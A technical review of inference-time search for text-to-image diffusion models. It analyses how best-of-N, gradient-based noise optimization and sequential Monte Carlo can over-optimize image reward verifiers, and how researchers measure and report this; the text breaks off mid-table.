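A checker that matches human judgments on ordinary images can still fail badly on images chosen by a search. For example, only 1% of the candidates for a hard prompt might be correct, and a checker might pass every correct image and 5% of the wrong ones. It would match human judgments about 95% of the time. But out of 10,000 candidates, it would pass 100 correct images and 495 wrong ones, so a search that returns a random passing image would be wrong about five times in six. The same checker would count every one of those results as a success. An audit therefore needs to include images the search selected, particularly for hard prompts.

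Some faults are visible in a single image and others only in a comparison, a distinction that *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) makes when designing penalties for fine-tuning. Unrequested garbled text is visible in a single image, but to detect drift, a judge has to compare the new image with the original model's image for the same prompt. The same check takes little extra compute in best-of-N search, because the first candidate is already an ordinary, unsearched image. One anime portrait is weak evidence of drift, but if the images for fifty different prompts all shift towards anime, the search is probably the cause.

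Loss of variety calls for measures that look at a whole set. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, summarizes each set by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its features in an image-recognition network, and compares them with the values for real images, marked r:

FID = ‖μ − μᵣ‖² + Tr(Σ + Σᵣ − 2(ΣΣᵣ)^½)

A lower FID is better. With a single feature, FID reduces to (μ − μᵣ)² + (σ − σᵣ)², where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation across the generated images, and μᵣ and σᵣ are the same values for the real images. If the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a generated set gets an FID of 0.25 if it has the right mean but half the spread, or if it has the right spread but its mean is off by 0.5. FID alone therefore can't show whether the images have lost variety or the typical image has changed.

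Precision and recall can separate hacking from real improvement. Precision is the share of generated images that fall in the region of feature space occupied by real images, and recall is the share of real images that fall in the region occupied by generated ones. In Ma and colleagues' ImageNet searches, precision rose while recall fell, which suggested that FID got worse because the images became less varied.

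These measures need a reference set and many images (Ma and colleagues used 50,000 for each FID value). Imaginary scenes have no real photographs to compare with, so researchers can instead repeat the whole search from different random seeds and measure how much the winners differ. The Vendi Score gives the effective number of distinct images in a set of n, from 1 if all are identical to n if they have nothing in common. Rawal and colleagues applied it to the candidates rather than the winners, but a search can still pick near-identical winners from a varied pool.

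### The minimum a paper should report

*Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (2026), an audit of automatic scoring on counting prompts, includes a reporting template that suits search well. One entry is the automatic score minus the human score. For search, the key measurement is how this gap changes with the budget. If a larger budget raises the automatic success rate from 70% to 80% but the human-judged rate only from 68% to 71%, the gap grows from 2 points to 9, and human judgements support only 3 of the 10 points of improvement.

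Many of the reported changes are small, so some could be due to chance. With 200 prompts and one comparison for each, a 55% win rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48% to 62%, which includes the 50% expected if there were no improvement.

A paper that claims search has improved a generator's images should report at least:

- the exact verifier and evaluators, with their versions, questions and thresholds, and how the search handles ties and invalid answers;
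- every score at every budget, including no search, with confidence intervals for the change on the same prompts;
- results from at least one evaluator with a different backbone and different training data from the verifier, along with the correlation between the two among candidates for the same prompt;
- human judgements of selected images at the lowest and highest budgets, including how often the automatic evaluator passes images that people reject;
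- the variety of the winners over repeated searches, if anyone will use the images as a set;
- a random sample of winners next to unsearched images for the same prompts.

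## What happens to images as search against one verifier grows?

Few experiments report every score at every budget. Ma and colleagues provide the fullest set of curves for a single verifier. They searched on ImageNet and tracked four measures of the results as the number of candidates grew.

### Better pictures, less varied sets

Their generator was SiT-XL, a diffusion-type model that makes small images from a class label, such as "husky", instead of a written prompt. For each image, they drew between 2 and 256 initial noises and turned each into a picture using 50 NFEs. They kept the noise whose picture a classifier scored highest for the intended class, then ran it again with 250 NFEs to make the final image. With 256 noises, the search alone took 256 × 50 = 12,800 NFEs per image. One set of runs used CLIP as the classifier, and the other used DINO, an image network that learned its features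 without labels, with a classification layer on top.

With both classifiers, the Inception Score kept rising. This score relies on a third classifier, InceptionV3, and its formula is

IS = exp( E[ KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ] ),

where p(y|x) is the spread of labels the classifier considers for one image, p(y) is the average of those spreads over the whole set, and KL measures how far apart the two are. The score is high when the classifier is sure about each image and the set covers many classes. Ma and colleagues chose the classes at random, so search could hardly change the coverage. The rise therefore mostly means that InceptionV3 became surer of each image, which is close to what the search was selecting for. Fifty near-identical huskies would not lower it.

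FID improved at first but began to worsen beyond a certain number of candidates, as precision rose and recall fell. Ma and colleagues attribute this partly to overfitting to the classifier, but mainly to the selected noises clustering in the regions the classifier scores highly.

Images can cluster even if the classifier makes no mistakes. Suppose some feature of husky photographs has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The generator's images have the same mean but a standard deviation of 1.5, because some of them are odd. A verifier picks the most typical candidate, the one whose feature is closest to 0. The mean stays at 0, so the one-feature version of FID is (σ − 1)², where σ is the standard deviation of the selected images.

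| Candidates per image | Standard deviation of selected images | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.72 |

Choosing between two candidates removes many of the odd images and brings the set close to the real photographs. With 16 candidates, almost every selected image shows the same standard husky. Each choice is reasonable on its own, but the verifier never compares an image with the others already in the set.

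A verifier that scores sets of images can avoid this. In one proof-of-concept run, Ma and colleagues started with 1,024 random images and added batches, each time choosing the candidate batch that brought the collection's mean and covariance closest to those of real photographs. FID improved, which shows that selection can bring a set's overall statistics closer to those of real images. Because FID was also the target, the improvement can't show that the pictures looked better. Ma and colleagues suggest set-level verifiers as a more fundamental remedy and leave them to future work.

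### Ninety-six candidates per prompt

For text prompts, Ma and colleagues used DrawBench, the 200 varied prompts used for the FLUX.1-dev results above. These results are for best-of-N with one verifier at a time, at 2,880 NFEs (96 candidates) per prompt. The last column is the average grade from their neutral grader, Gemini 1.5 Flash.

| Verifier used in the search | Aesthetic | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini grade |
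|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |

Searching with the aesthetic predictor raised the aesthetic score by 10% and lowered CLIPScore by about 3%, from 0.71 to 0.69. Searching with CLIPScore raised CLIPScore by 15% and lowered the aesthetic score by 2%. These losses are small, and the results have no error bars. Rounding also makes the CLIPScore loss uncertain, since the actual drop could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.03. Searching with ImageReward lowered none of the scores. Riise and colleagues, working with Infinity-2B, likewise saw the least hacking on compositional prompts when they used ImageReward or a vision-language model.

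Under the normal model described earlier, the size of the trade-off gives the correlation between a held-out score and the verifier. It equals the change in the held-out score divided by the change in that score when it is the search target. Aesthetic search lowered CLIPScore by 0.02, while CLIPScore search raised it by 0.11, which implies a correlation of about −0.18. In the other direction, CLIPScore search lowered the aesthetic score by 0.11, while aesthetic search raised it by 0.59, which implies about −0.19. Under the model, the two estimates should be equal. They nearly are, though with figures this coarse the close match is partly luck.

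A weak negative correlation among ordinary candidates is enough to explain the trade-off, even if the search found no rare images that fool the aesthetic predictor. If the model still held at 10,000 candidates, the expected maximum would rise from about 2.5 standard deviations with 96 candidates to 3.9, and the loss of CLIPScore would grow only from about 0.02 to 0.03. A rare flaw that the predictor scores very highly would make this extrapolation wrong, and 96 candidates may be too few to reveal one.

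These results show no sign that individual images collapsed. Ma and colleagues contrast this with earlier fine-tuning work, in which extensive training on aesthetic or CLIP rewards pushed a model towards a single kind of high-reward image.

Best-of-N chooses only among the generator's ordinary images, which limits how often it can select a rare kind of damage. If a fraction p of ordinary images have the damage, the chance that at least one of N candidates has it, and so the chance that the winner does, is at most N × p. With 96 candidates and damage in one image out of 10,000, fewer than 1% of winners can have it, however highly the verifier scores it. For half the winners to be damaged at this budget, at least 0.7% of ordinary images would have to be damaged. The protection weakens as N grows, and it does not cover common faults, such as badly drawn hands.

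The Gemini grades rose in all three searches, which is some evidence that the images improved overall. But each grade is an average of five ratings, some of which had much more room to rise than others. Without search, FLUX.1-dev's images scored 97 for internal consistency, 93 for visual quality and 89 for accuracy to the prompt, but only 74 for emotional resonance and 68 for originality. If aesthetic search had cut accuracy by 5 points and raised both emotional resonance and originality by 7, the average would have risen by 1.8, almost exactly the rise in the table. Ma and colleagues broke the grades down only for their combined verifier, so we can't rule this out from the published figures. The grader is also a single model, and it may favor some of the same image features as the verifiers.

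The larger limitation is that each row covers one budget, so the table doesn't show whether a score peaked at 30 candidates and then fell or was still rising at 96. The paper does plot DrawBench results across budgets, but that curve used the combined verifier, not a single one.

It does give results at a few budgets for a weaker kind of single verifier, which doesn't use the prompt and gives higher scores to images that changed little, in CLIP's feature space, during the last part of denoising. With this verifier, the ImageReward score rose from 0.97 to 0.99 after 4 rounds of search and 1.04 after 16, while the aesthetic score fell from 5.79 to 5.76 and then 5.72. CLIPScore stayed at 0.71. This is another mild trade-off, but 16 rounds is a small search.

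### A curve that keeps rising

Sabour and colleagues provide a longer curve for best-of-N, which they used as a baseline for their own search method. They tested it on UniGenBench++, a benchmark with 600 short English prompts that test skills such as style, attributes, logical reasoning and written text. Skywork-VL Reward, the vision-language model they used for single-image questions, guided the search, and a different model, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-72B, judged the results. Each score is the percentage of images that the judge considered to meet the criteria.

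| Candidates per prompt | FLUX.1-dev, mean score | Logical reasoning | Written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (no search) | 61.78 | 24.08 | 30.17 |
| 8 | 65.40 | 29.36 | 35.06 |
| 16 | 67.57 | 31.19 | 36.49 |
| 64 | 70.93 | 38.30 | 42.82 |
| 128 | 72.77 | 41.97 | 44.54 |
| 256 | 73.75 | 45.18 | 44.83 |

The mean score rose by 12 points with no downturn. Hard categories gained the most, and the score for logical reasoning nearly doubled. The score for one category, relationships between objects, fell from 75.00 to 74.24 between 64 and 128 candidates but recovered to 75.51 at 256. That drop was much smaller than the variation among the images generated for each prompt.

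Gains slowed towards the end, from 1.84 points between 64 and 128 candidates to 0.98 between 128 and 256. Sabour and colleagues also tested FLUX.1-schnell, a faster relative of FLUX.1-dev that gives up some variety for quality. Its mean rose from 67.37 without search to 76.89 at 128 candidates and 77.41 at 256. Both curves could be levelling off, but neither shows what would happen at 2,000 candidates.

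N also differs here in that it counts the candidates for all four images the benchmark requires per prompt. The compute figures show this: FLUX.1-dev takes 180 evaluations to make four images without search, or 45 each, and the largest search, with N = 256, is reported at 11,520 evaluations, which is 256 × 45. That leaves 64 candidates for each image kept, compared with 96 in the DrawBench experiment, so selection was about as strong as on DrawBench despite the larger N.

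Skywork also built its reward model, the verifier, on a smaller model from the same Qwen2.5-VL family as the judge, so a shared bias could account for part of the climb in scores. Both models assess mainly whether an image fits its prompt. The benchmark doesn't measure whether the four images for a prompt became more alike, so it can't detect the loss of variety that appeared on ImageNet.

Still, the result is hard to dismiss as hacking alone. The judge scored ten separate categories, while the search used one general question about whether the prompt was a correct caption for a sharp image. A quirk shared by the judge and the verifier could easily inflate one or two categories but is less likely to explain gains in all ten.

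### Has anyone measured a downturn?

No published curve appears to show human ratings, or a held-out evaluator's overall grade, clearly rising and then falling for single images chosen by best-of-N. The FID curve on ImageNet reverses direction, but FID measures a set of images rather than individual ones. CLIPScore falls when the search selects for aesthetic score, but it measures only how well an image matches its prompt, which is one side of the trade-off with aesthetics.

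*Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) comes closest to showing a downturn in image quality. Before any fine-tuning, it compared five reward models with best-of-N, using each to select the highest-scoring of 16, 64 and 256 images for the same prompt. The images selected with BLIP-2, a general image–text model, got worse as N grew. At larger N, some images selected with CLIP looked less realistic, and some selected with ImageReward showed objects partly out of view.

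This is what over-optimization should look like, and it involves verifiers that people use. But the evidence is example images that the researchers judged by eye, with no ratings or counts. They were also arguing for a different kind of reward, so they had a reason to choose examples in which the existing ones failed. The decline with BLIP-2 is believable because BLIP-2 matched human judgement poorly to begin with. The flaws under CLIP and ImageReward could be typical or limited to a few bad samples.

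Human raters have so far found that search improves images at small budgets. Guimarães and Perona (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning*, recruited 249 people to judge whether images matched their prompts. Three people rated each image, and the majority decided. ImageReward guided every search. The last column shows the paper's own method, which starts with eight candidates and drops the weaker ones partway through denoising. It uses the same number of network evaluations as best-of-4.

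| Generator | No search | Best of 4 | 8 candidates, pruned early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 43.1% | 59.4% | 62.4% |
| SDXL | 53.1% | 68.2% | 71.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 78.7% | 83.1% | 84.1% |

With 553 prompts per cell, the gains from best-of-4 on the two older generators are far too large to be chance. They are also larger than the gains on GenEval, the detector-based benchmark that supplied the prompts. On SDXL, for example, the GenEval score rose 10 points, from 0.529 to 0.629, while the score from human raters rose 15 points. So at this scale, ImageReward selected images that people also considered better matches. The raters judged only whether an image matched its prompt, so a picture could have passed while looking worse.

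One comparison in the same study does point towards hacking. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DSearch, a method that branches from promising partial images, reached a higher ImageReward score than best-of-4 (0.783 against 0.655), but people judged that fewer of its images matched the prompt (51.4% against 59.4%). SDXL showed the same pattern, with a smaller gap in human judgements (64.9% against 68.2%). DSearch still did better than no search. The comparison doesn't track a single method as it searches more, because DSearch intervenes during sampling and best-of-N does not. The lower approval could therefore come from how DSearch searches rather than from how far it pushed the score.

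Guimarães and Perona also found that, once ImageReward was high, raising it further barely improved GenEval scores, which suggests a plateau. For their larger searches, which used up to 16 times the compute of a single image, they reported only the ImageReward score that guided the search, so these results can't show whether people's approval levelled off or fell.

Other work uses automatic judges to test larger budgets. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which compares best-of-N with reinforcement learning, cites a study by Wang and Ying on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In that study, the trained models' advantage over best-of-N from the original model shrank or reversed at large N. If best-of-N had declined severely on the measures they used, that advantage would have grown. But the paper also cites a small human study, in another setting, that found a smaller gain than a GenEval-style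 detector had measured.

For large searches with its image generator, *SANA 1.5* (2025) fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model as a verifier to judge whether an image matched its prompt, and ran the candidates through a tournament. To limit overfitting, the verifier's training data excluded prompts from the GenEval benchmark and used images from a different generator. According to *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, this search raised the GenEval score to 0.96 out of 1. The verifier and GenEval both test prompt match, so a high score was likely if the search worked at all. The score also doesn't show whether the images became uglier.

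## Can search push images outside what the generator normally makes?

Best-of-N can't push images far outside the generator's normal range, because every candidate is an ordinary sample. It can only make some of those samples more common among its winners, and only up to a limit. Take one image, and let u be the share of ordinary images for the same prompt that score below it. If no scores tie, best-of-N multiplies that image's probability by

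N × u^(N−1),

since any of the N candidates could be this image and the other N − 1 must all score lower. The factor never exceeds N. This is where the N × p limit on rare defects, described earlier, comes from.

The average logarithm of this factor over the winners is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The KL divergence of best-of-N output from the generator's normal output is about 3.6 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for 96 candidates, and only 8.2 for 10,000. Fine-tuning methods often penalize KL to keep a model close to its original behaviour, but a small KL protects against rare defects much less than the N × p limit does. Another method with the same KL of 3.6 nats could show a one-in-10,000 defect in 46% of its images, compared with less than 1% for best-of-96. KL is an average, so one rare event can become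 far more common without raising it much.

The limit applies to good images as well as bad ones. If only one in 10,000 of the clocks a generator draws shows 4:45, best-of-96 will find a correct one less than 1% of the time. Sabour and colleagues want images that the generator almost never makes, so they steer the sampling with gradients.

### When the candidates move towards the reward

The N × p limit applies only if each candidate is an ordinary sample from the generator. The candidates don't have to be independent, because the chance that at least one has the defect is at most the sum of their separate chances. But once a search uses scores to guide where it samples next, the later candidates are no longer ordinary samples, so the limit no longer applies.

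Suppose a defect appears only when 14 independent features of the noise are all bad, and each is bad half the time. One ordinary image in 16,384 has the defect, so best-of-85 returns it at most about 0.5% of the time. Suppose also that the verifier's score rises a little with every bad feature. A different search starts from one noise sample, redraws one feature at a time and keeps any change that raises the score. Six passes through the 14 features also take 85 images, counting the first. By then each feature is bad with probability 127/128, so the image has the defect about 90% of the time.

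The second search succeeds because the verifier gives partial credit. If the score rose only when all 14 features were bad, the search would have no signal to guide it and would rarely find the defect. Random sampling could have produced the final noise of either search, because Gaussian noise can take any value, so "outside the normal range" always means very improbable rather than impossible.

### Does local search hack less?

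Zero-order search and search over paths both move towards higher reward in small steps. Ma and colleagues hoped that this would limit hacking, and on ImageNet it partly did. With DINO as the verifier, both methods kept raising the Inception Score while losing less variety than best-of-N. This is likely because each search stays near its own random start, so separate searches for the same class, such as husky, tend to end at different images.

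The benefit depended on the step size. With small steps, zero-order search scored slightly worse and used compute less efficiently. The largest steps gave the best Inception Score, but FID began to worsen beyond about 1,000 NFEs, or at most 20 candidates per image at 50 NFEs each. Search over paths may also be less local than it sounds. In each round, Ma and colleagues added noise over an interval of 0.78, then removed it over an interval of 0.81. If the full range from image to noise is 1, as it appears to be, each branch loses most of its picture before the sampler generates a new one.

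Their DrawBench experiments gave all three algorithms the same budget, so the results can show whether locality also reduces the trade-off between scores. The table gives each local search's gains as a percentage of what best-of-N gained with the same verifier.

| Verifier used in the search | Zero-order: verifier's own score | Zero-order: Gemini grade | Paths: verifier's own score | Paths: Gemini grade |
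|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 92% | 92% | 88% | 90% |
| CLIPScore | 91% | 64% | 91% | 62% |
| ImageReward | 87% | 69% | 85% | 73% |

The local searches scored lower than best-of-N on both the verifier and the neutral grader. If locality prevented hacking, they would score lower on the verifier but higher on the neutral grader. With the other two verifiers and the Gemini grade counted as held-out evaluators, a local search scored higher than best-of-N in 3 of 18 comparisons, tied in 2 and scored lower in 13.

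The three wins do occur where raising the verifier's score lowers another score. With CLIPScore as the verifier, best-of-N raised CLIPScore by 0.11 and lowered the aesthetic score by 0.11, while zero-order search raised CLIPScore by 0.10 and lowered the aesthetic score by 0.07. Under the normal model, best-of-N would have lowered the aesthetic score by about 0.10 if it had stopped at the same CLIPScore as zero-order search. Zero-order search is therefore ahead by about 0.03 on the ten-point aesthetic scale, and the results have no error bars.

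The simplest explanation is that local search optimizes the verifier less. Under the same model, best-of-N would need only about 35 to 60 candidates, instead of 96, to match the local searches' verifier scores. Ye and colleagues also found that, with 200 verifier calls per search, zero-order search and search over paths scored below best-of-N on all five verifiers they tried, on both SDXL and FLUX.1-dev. Drawing fewer candidates in best-of-N also gives milder optimization, with less compute. The DrawBench comparison doesn't test the benefit for variety, because it keeps only one image per prompt.

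### Following the gradient

Gradient-based noise optimization can move much further from an ordinary sample. The method that later papers usually compare against is direct noise optimization (DNO), from Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*. They treat the whole sampler as a function M that turns noise z into an image, and look for the noise that maximizes the reward r(M(z)). The search draws z at random and then repeats the step

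z ← z + ℓ ∇r(M(z)),

where ∇r(M(z)) is the direction in noise space that raises the reward fastest and ℓ is the step size. If the reward has no usable gradient, the method estimates one from extra evaluations.

With a stochastic sampler, z includes the initial noise and the noise added at every later step. Zhai and colleagues ran DNO this way, with 100 sampling steps and 50 rounds of optimization. One noise array for Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16,384 numbers, so the search could adjust more than 1.6 million numbers to raise a single score.

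Tang and colleagues prove that, averaged over random starts, each step raises the reward by at least

(ℓ − ℓ²L/2) × the average squared length of the gradient,

provided that the gradient changes by no more than L times the distance the noise moves. The guarantee is useful only when ℓ is below 2/L. If a tiny change in the noise turns the gradient in a new direction, L is large and only tiny steps are safe. The theorem also covers only the reward, so it holds equally well when the reward rises because the image is fooling the verifier.

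Ye and colleagues expect unstable gradients because the derivative has to pass back through a long chain of denoising steps and because reward models tend to be very sensitive to fine detail. Poor predictions of the finished image cause a related problem for methods that steer the sampling. When Sabour and colleagues took gradients through the usual blurry estimate of the finished image, their search scored 72.90 on UniGenBench++, against 73.75 for best-of-N with the same number of function evaluations. Gradients through their sharper flow-map prediction raised the score to 75.55 with fewer evaluations.

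### Keeping the noise ordinary

Gaussian noise with many dimensions has an almost fixed length. For a standard SDXL image, the initial noise has 4 × 128 × 128 = 65,536 numbers, and its length is nearly always within about 2 of √65,536 = 256. A few large gradient steps can move the length well outside that range, giving the network inputs unlike any in its training. To prevent this, Ma and colleagues rescale the noise to the normal length after every step, as described earlier.

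Rescaling corrects the array's length but doesn't remove patterns among its numbers. For example, an array of 65,536 ones also has a length of exactly 256, but no random draw would look like it. Gradient ascent won't produce anything so simple, but it can introduce subtler patterns without changing the length.

When Tang and colleagues introduced DNO, they observed that the plain version sometimes produced high-reward images that the original generator would not make. They called this out-of-distribution reward hacking. To counter it, they added a penalty for improbable noise, called probability regularization. The penalty relies on concentration inequalities, which limit how far averages over many independent random numbers are likely to stray from their expected values. Such a test can check, for example, whether the numbers in the noise average about 0 and whether neighbouring numbers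 are uncorrelated. The array of ones would fail both checks.

No such penalty can rule out every rare defect. A sensible test must pass nearly all ordinary noise, so it will usually also pass the one-in-a-billion noise sample that produces an image the verifier badly overrates. Random sampling would almost never find that sample, but following a gradient might lead directly to it. The penalty can therefore keep the noise ordinary in the ways it measures without restoring anything like the N × p limit.

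Zhai and colleagues also argue that regularizing the noise is insufficient, but for a different reason. They prove that two noises that are close together can produce image distributions that are far apart. This is a good argument against only limiting how far the noise moves, but a weaker one against Tang and colleagues' penalty, which measures how probable the noise is rather than its distance from the starting noise. Distance is also a poor measure of damage, since two independent SDXL noises are typically about 362 apart and both make normal images.

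Their own method, MIRA, tries to regularize the image instead. In principle, it subtracts from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence between the images from the optimized noise and those from the original noise. Nobody can compute that divergence directly, so MIRA substitutes a quantity based on the network's score, the ∇ log p term from the sampling equations. It adds up the squared length of the score over all denoising steps, weighted by the noise level. If the total is S₀ for the original noise and S for the current one, the penalty is

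β(S₀ − S),

where β sets its strength.

As implemented, MIRA's penalty becomes negative when S is larger than S₀, which turns it into a bonus. A KL divergence can never be negative, so the penalty is not a true measure of distance. The human comparisons reported earlier suggest that MIRA still works well in practice. Zhai and colleagues also report almost no drift in MIRA's images as the reward rises, while DNO's images drift further as the search continues. One of their two drift measures is the penalty that MIRA minimizes, so the other, CMMD, which measures the distance between sets of images, is better evidence.

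In the paper's clearest example of failure, DNO optimized a reward for darkness and made the images almost completely black, losing the white cat that one prompt requested. The verifier scored these images correctly, since a black image does maximize darkness. The example shows how far DNO can move an image from its prompt when nothing in the reward protects the content.

Sabour and colleagues consider gradient-based noise optimization much less dangerous. They say that ReNO, a gradient method that changes only the initial noise, keeps its images tied to the generator's distribution, unlike methods that alter the sampling process itself. This is true in the sense that the generator's denoising steps are unchanged. Their results show no obvious damage from ReNO on ordinary prompts, but little benefit either. On GenEval, with the same fast generator and a mix of four scorers as the verifier,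 ReNO reached 0.71 with 1,280 NFEs, while best-of-N reached 0.73 with 128.

Ye and colleagues provide the best available record of images getting worse under DNO. They optimized PickScore on SDXL and printed the score every five steps for four examples. The average rose from 22.7 to 24.6 after 5 steps, 25.2 after 10 and 26.0 after 30. The rise was uneven, and one image's score fell by more than a point between steps 10 and 15, as one might expect if the gradient were changing direction quickly. They report that unnatural patterns appeared in the fine texture as the search went on, and that the images eventually collapsed.

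Ye and colleagues conclude that probability regularization does not prevent this kind of hacking. The case supports them, but it has only four examples, no held-out scores and no human ratings. The result also depends on the strength of the penalty, since a weak one would fail in the same way. DNO was also optimizing harder than the methods it lost to. It gained 3.4 points in these examples, while best-of-200 gained an average of 2.6 on SDXL in the main experiments. The prompts may differ, but DNO's images at step 10, when it had gained 2.5 points, would make a fairer comparison than those at step 30. Ye and colleagues left DNO out of their main comparisons because it was unstable, so they don't compare it with the other methods at similar gains.

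### Searching only the coarse part of the noise

Their alternative, Spectral Evolution Search (SES), uses no gradients and changes only the coarse part of the noise. It starts with a wavelet transform, which separates an array into coarse and fine parts. Their version replaces each 2 × 2 block of numbers with one scaled average and three differences. The averages form a smaller array, and SES repeats the transform on the averages three more times. For SDXL, this leaves 256 coarse numbers, each summarizing a 16 × 16 block of the original noise. SES searches only these 256 and freezes the other 65,280 numbers.

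The search then runs as follows:

1. Draw 10 sets of coarse numbers from a Gaussian distribution, which at first has mean 0 and variance 1, like ordinary noise.
2. Combine each set with the frozen fine part, reverse the wavelet transform, generate the complete image and score it.
3. Keep the five best sets found so far, including those from earlier rounds.
4. Set the mean and variance of each coarse number to their values among those five, and draw the next 10 sets from the new distribution.
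5. After 20 rounds, or 200 verifier calls, draw one last set and generate the final image from it.

This way of updating a distribution from its best samples is called the cross-entropy method. SES includes a smoothing factor that is supposed to stop the distribution from narrowing too early, but its default value is 0.00001, so it has almost no effect.

The coarse part is searched because it has more influence on the image. Ye and colleagues derive a rule in which the effect of a change in the initial noise falls as its spatial frequency rises, in proportion to frequency^(−β/2). They measured β at about 1.29 for SDXL's compressed images, so by the rule a pattern 16 times finer changes the result about one-sixth as much.

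With 200 verifier calls on SDXL, SES reached an aesthetic score of 6.55, compared with 6.35 for best-of-N. On FLUX.1-dev the scores were 7.03 and 6.80. Freezing the fine part does not explain the gain by itself. Plain random search over the coarse numbers scored 6.28 on SDXL, no better than ordinary best-of-N, and adding the cross-entropy updates raised the score to 6.49 in the same set of tests. The N × p limit still applies to random search over the coarse numbers, because it draws every candidate from the generator's normal distribution. The cross-entropy updates, which produce the gain, also remove this limit.

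### Can frozen noise prevent damaged texture?

SES probably makes it harder for search to find the fine-grained patterns that fool reward models, because a search over 256 numbers has far fewer ways to construct an adversarial pattern than a search over 65,536. Ye and colleagues claim that SES physically rules out these patterns, which is too strong. SES freezes fine detail in the noise, not in the image, and the generator is highly non-linear, so changing the coarse noise can still change the fine texture of the finished image.

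If fine noise has little effect on the image, it is not obvious why DNO would do its damage there, as their explanation claims. One possible answer is that fine noise still has one-sixth of the effect and contains more than 99% of the noise values, so many small changes could add up. A verifier that is very sensitive to fine detail would make this easier. DNO can also optimize the noise added late in stochastic sampling. The rule for initial noise doesn't cover this later noise, which could affect texture more directly.

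The cross-reward tests described earlier are the main evidence that SES avoids hacking, but they did not include DNO, so they can't show that freezing the fine noise is what prevents hacking. A more direct test would be to run the cross-entropy search once on the coarse numbers and once on the whole array, then compare held-out scores at the same verifier score. Ye and colleagues ran both versions but compared only the score being optimized, an aesthetic score that reached 6.49 for the coarse search and 5.96 for the full one.

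### Does SES stay within the normal range?

SES starts with the generator's own noise distribution but leaves it as the search runs. The mean of the coarse numbers moves away from 0, and their variance shrinks to a small value. Ye and colleagues interpret the change in mean as a move towards high-reward images and the drop in variance as a shift from exploring to refining.

Both changes would also happen if the verifier's scores were random. The average of five random sets of 256 numbers has a length of about 7, not 0, and the variance of five samples around their own average is 0.8, not 1. Later rounds sample around the survivors of earlier ones, so the distribution keeps narrowing even with random scores.

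A narrow distribution can still produce ordinary samples. The expected squared length of a new candidate is the squared length of the mean plus the sum of the variances, which equals the average squared length of the five sets that SES kept. The mean therefore grows enough to make up for the shrinking variance. Draws from the final distribution would look much alike, but each one could pass for ordinary noise. A single search loses variety, but a user who wants several different pictures can repeat it from new noise.

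The main risk is that, if the verifier gives higher scores to unusual coarse patterns, selection can make the surviving sets slightly stranger in every round. SES has no penalty to counter this. Checking the length of the complete noise would not reveal the problem, because even if all 256 coarse numbers were 0, the length would fall only from 256 to 255.5, which is within the normal variation. Since those 256 numbers have the most influence on the image, a useful check would have to examine them separately from the frozen part.

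## Does sequential Monte Carlo avoid over-optimization?

Best-of-N and noise optimization search for the highest score they can reach, limited only by the compute budget. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) denoises a population of partial images and copies the promising ones. It is usually designed to sample from a distribution, fixed in advance, that favours high-scoring images but stays tied to what the generator normally makes. Extra compute should bring the samples closer to that distribution instead of pushing the score ever higher. This is the main reason to think that SMC might avoid over-optimization, which papers on SMC mostly call verifier hacking.

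### The reward-tilted distribution

The target is the reward-tilted distribution:

p*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/α) / Z

Here p(x) is the probability that the generator makes image x, r(x) is the verifier's score, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one image scores α higher than another, tilting multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by e ≈ 2.7. The score dominates when α is small and has almost no effect when α is very large.

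The same distribution solves an optimization problem. Among all distributions q, it gives the highest value of

(average reward under q) − α × KL(q ‖ p),

so α is the price, in reward, of each nat of departure from the generator.

In the normal model used earlier, where the verifier's score and a held-out score have correlation ρ, tilting raises the average verifier score by 1/α standard deviations and changes the average held-out score by ρ/α standard deviations. The held-out score therefore changes by ρ standard deviations for each standard deviation the verifier's score gains, as in best-of-N. The DrawBench results implied a ρ of roughly −0.19 for aesthetics and prompt match. At that correlation, even a perfect sampler would lower the held-out score by 0.19 standard deviations for each standard deviation it added to the verifier's score.

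There is a good theoretical reason to expect more variety from SMC than from best-of-N, but no reason to expect a better trade-off between two scores. Best-of-96 raises the verifier's score by 2.5 standard deviations and shrinks its spread among the winners from 1 to about 0.43. Tilting with α = 0.4 raises the score by the same amount but leaves the spread at 1.

### Propose, score, weight, resample

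Nobody can sample the tilted distribution directly, because the verifier works on finished images and the generator builds them gradually. SMC approximates it in four steps, which it repeats during denoising:

1. **Propose.** Each particle takes a denoising step with a stochastic sampler.
2. **Score.** The algorithm computes each particle's clean-image estimate and runs the verifier on it, which gives a predicted reward r̂.
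3. **Weight.** In a basic version, each particle gets the weight exp((r̂_new − r̂_old)/α), which depends on how much its predicted reward has changed since the last weighting.
4. **Resample.** The algorithm draws a new population of the same size, choosing each particle with probability proportional to its weight, and then resets the weights to be equal.

If the first weight is based on the change in predicted reward from zero, the changes along a particle's history add up to its final reward, and its weights multiply to exp(r(x)/α), the factor in the tilted distribution. Errors in the early predictions cancel out of this product. But if an early error causes the algorithm to drop a particle, no later correction can bring it back. A similar particle would survive if the number of particles were unlimited, but may not when there are only four.

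Suppose four particles have predicted rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 4. The table shows each particle's share of the total weight and the average number of copies it leaves, first with the reward at full strength and α = 1, then with the reward at quarter strength.

| Predicted reward | Weight, full strength | Copies | Weight, quarter strength | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 0.06 | 15.0% | 0.60 |
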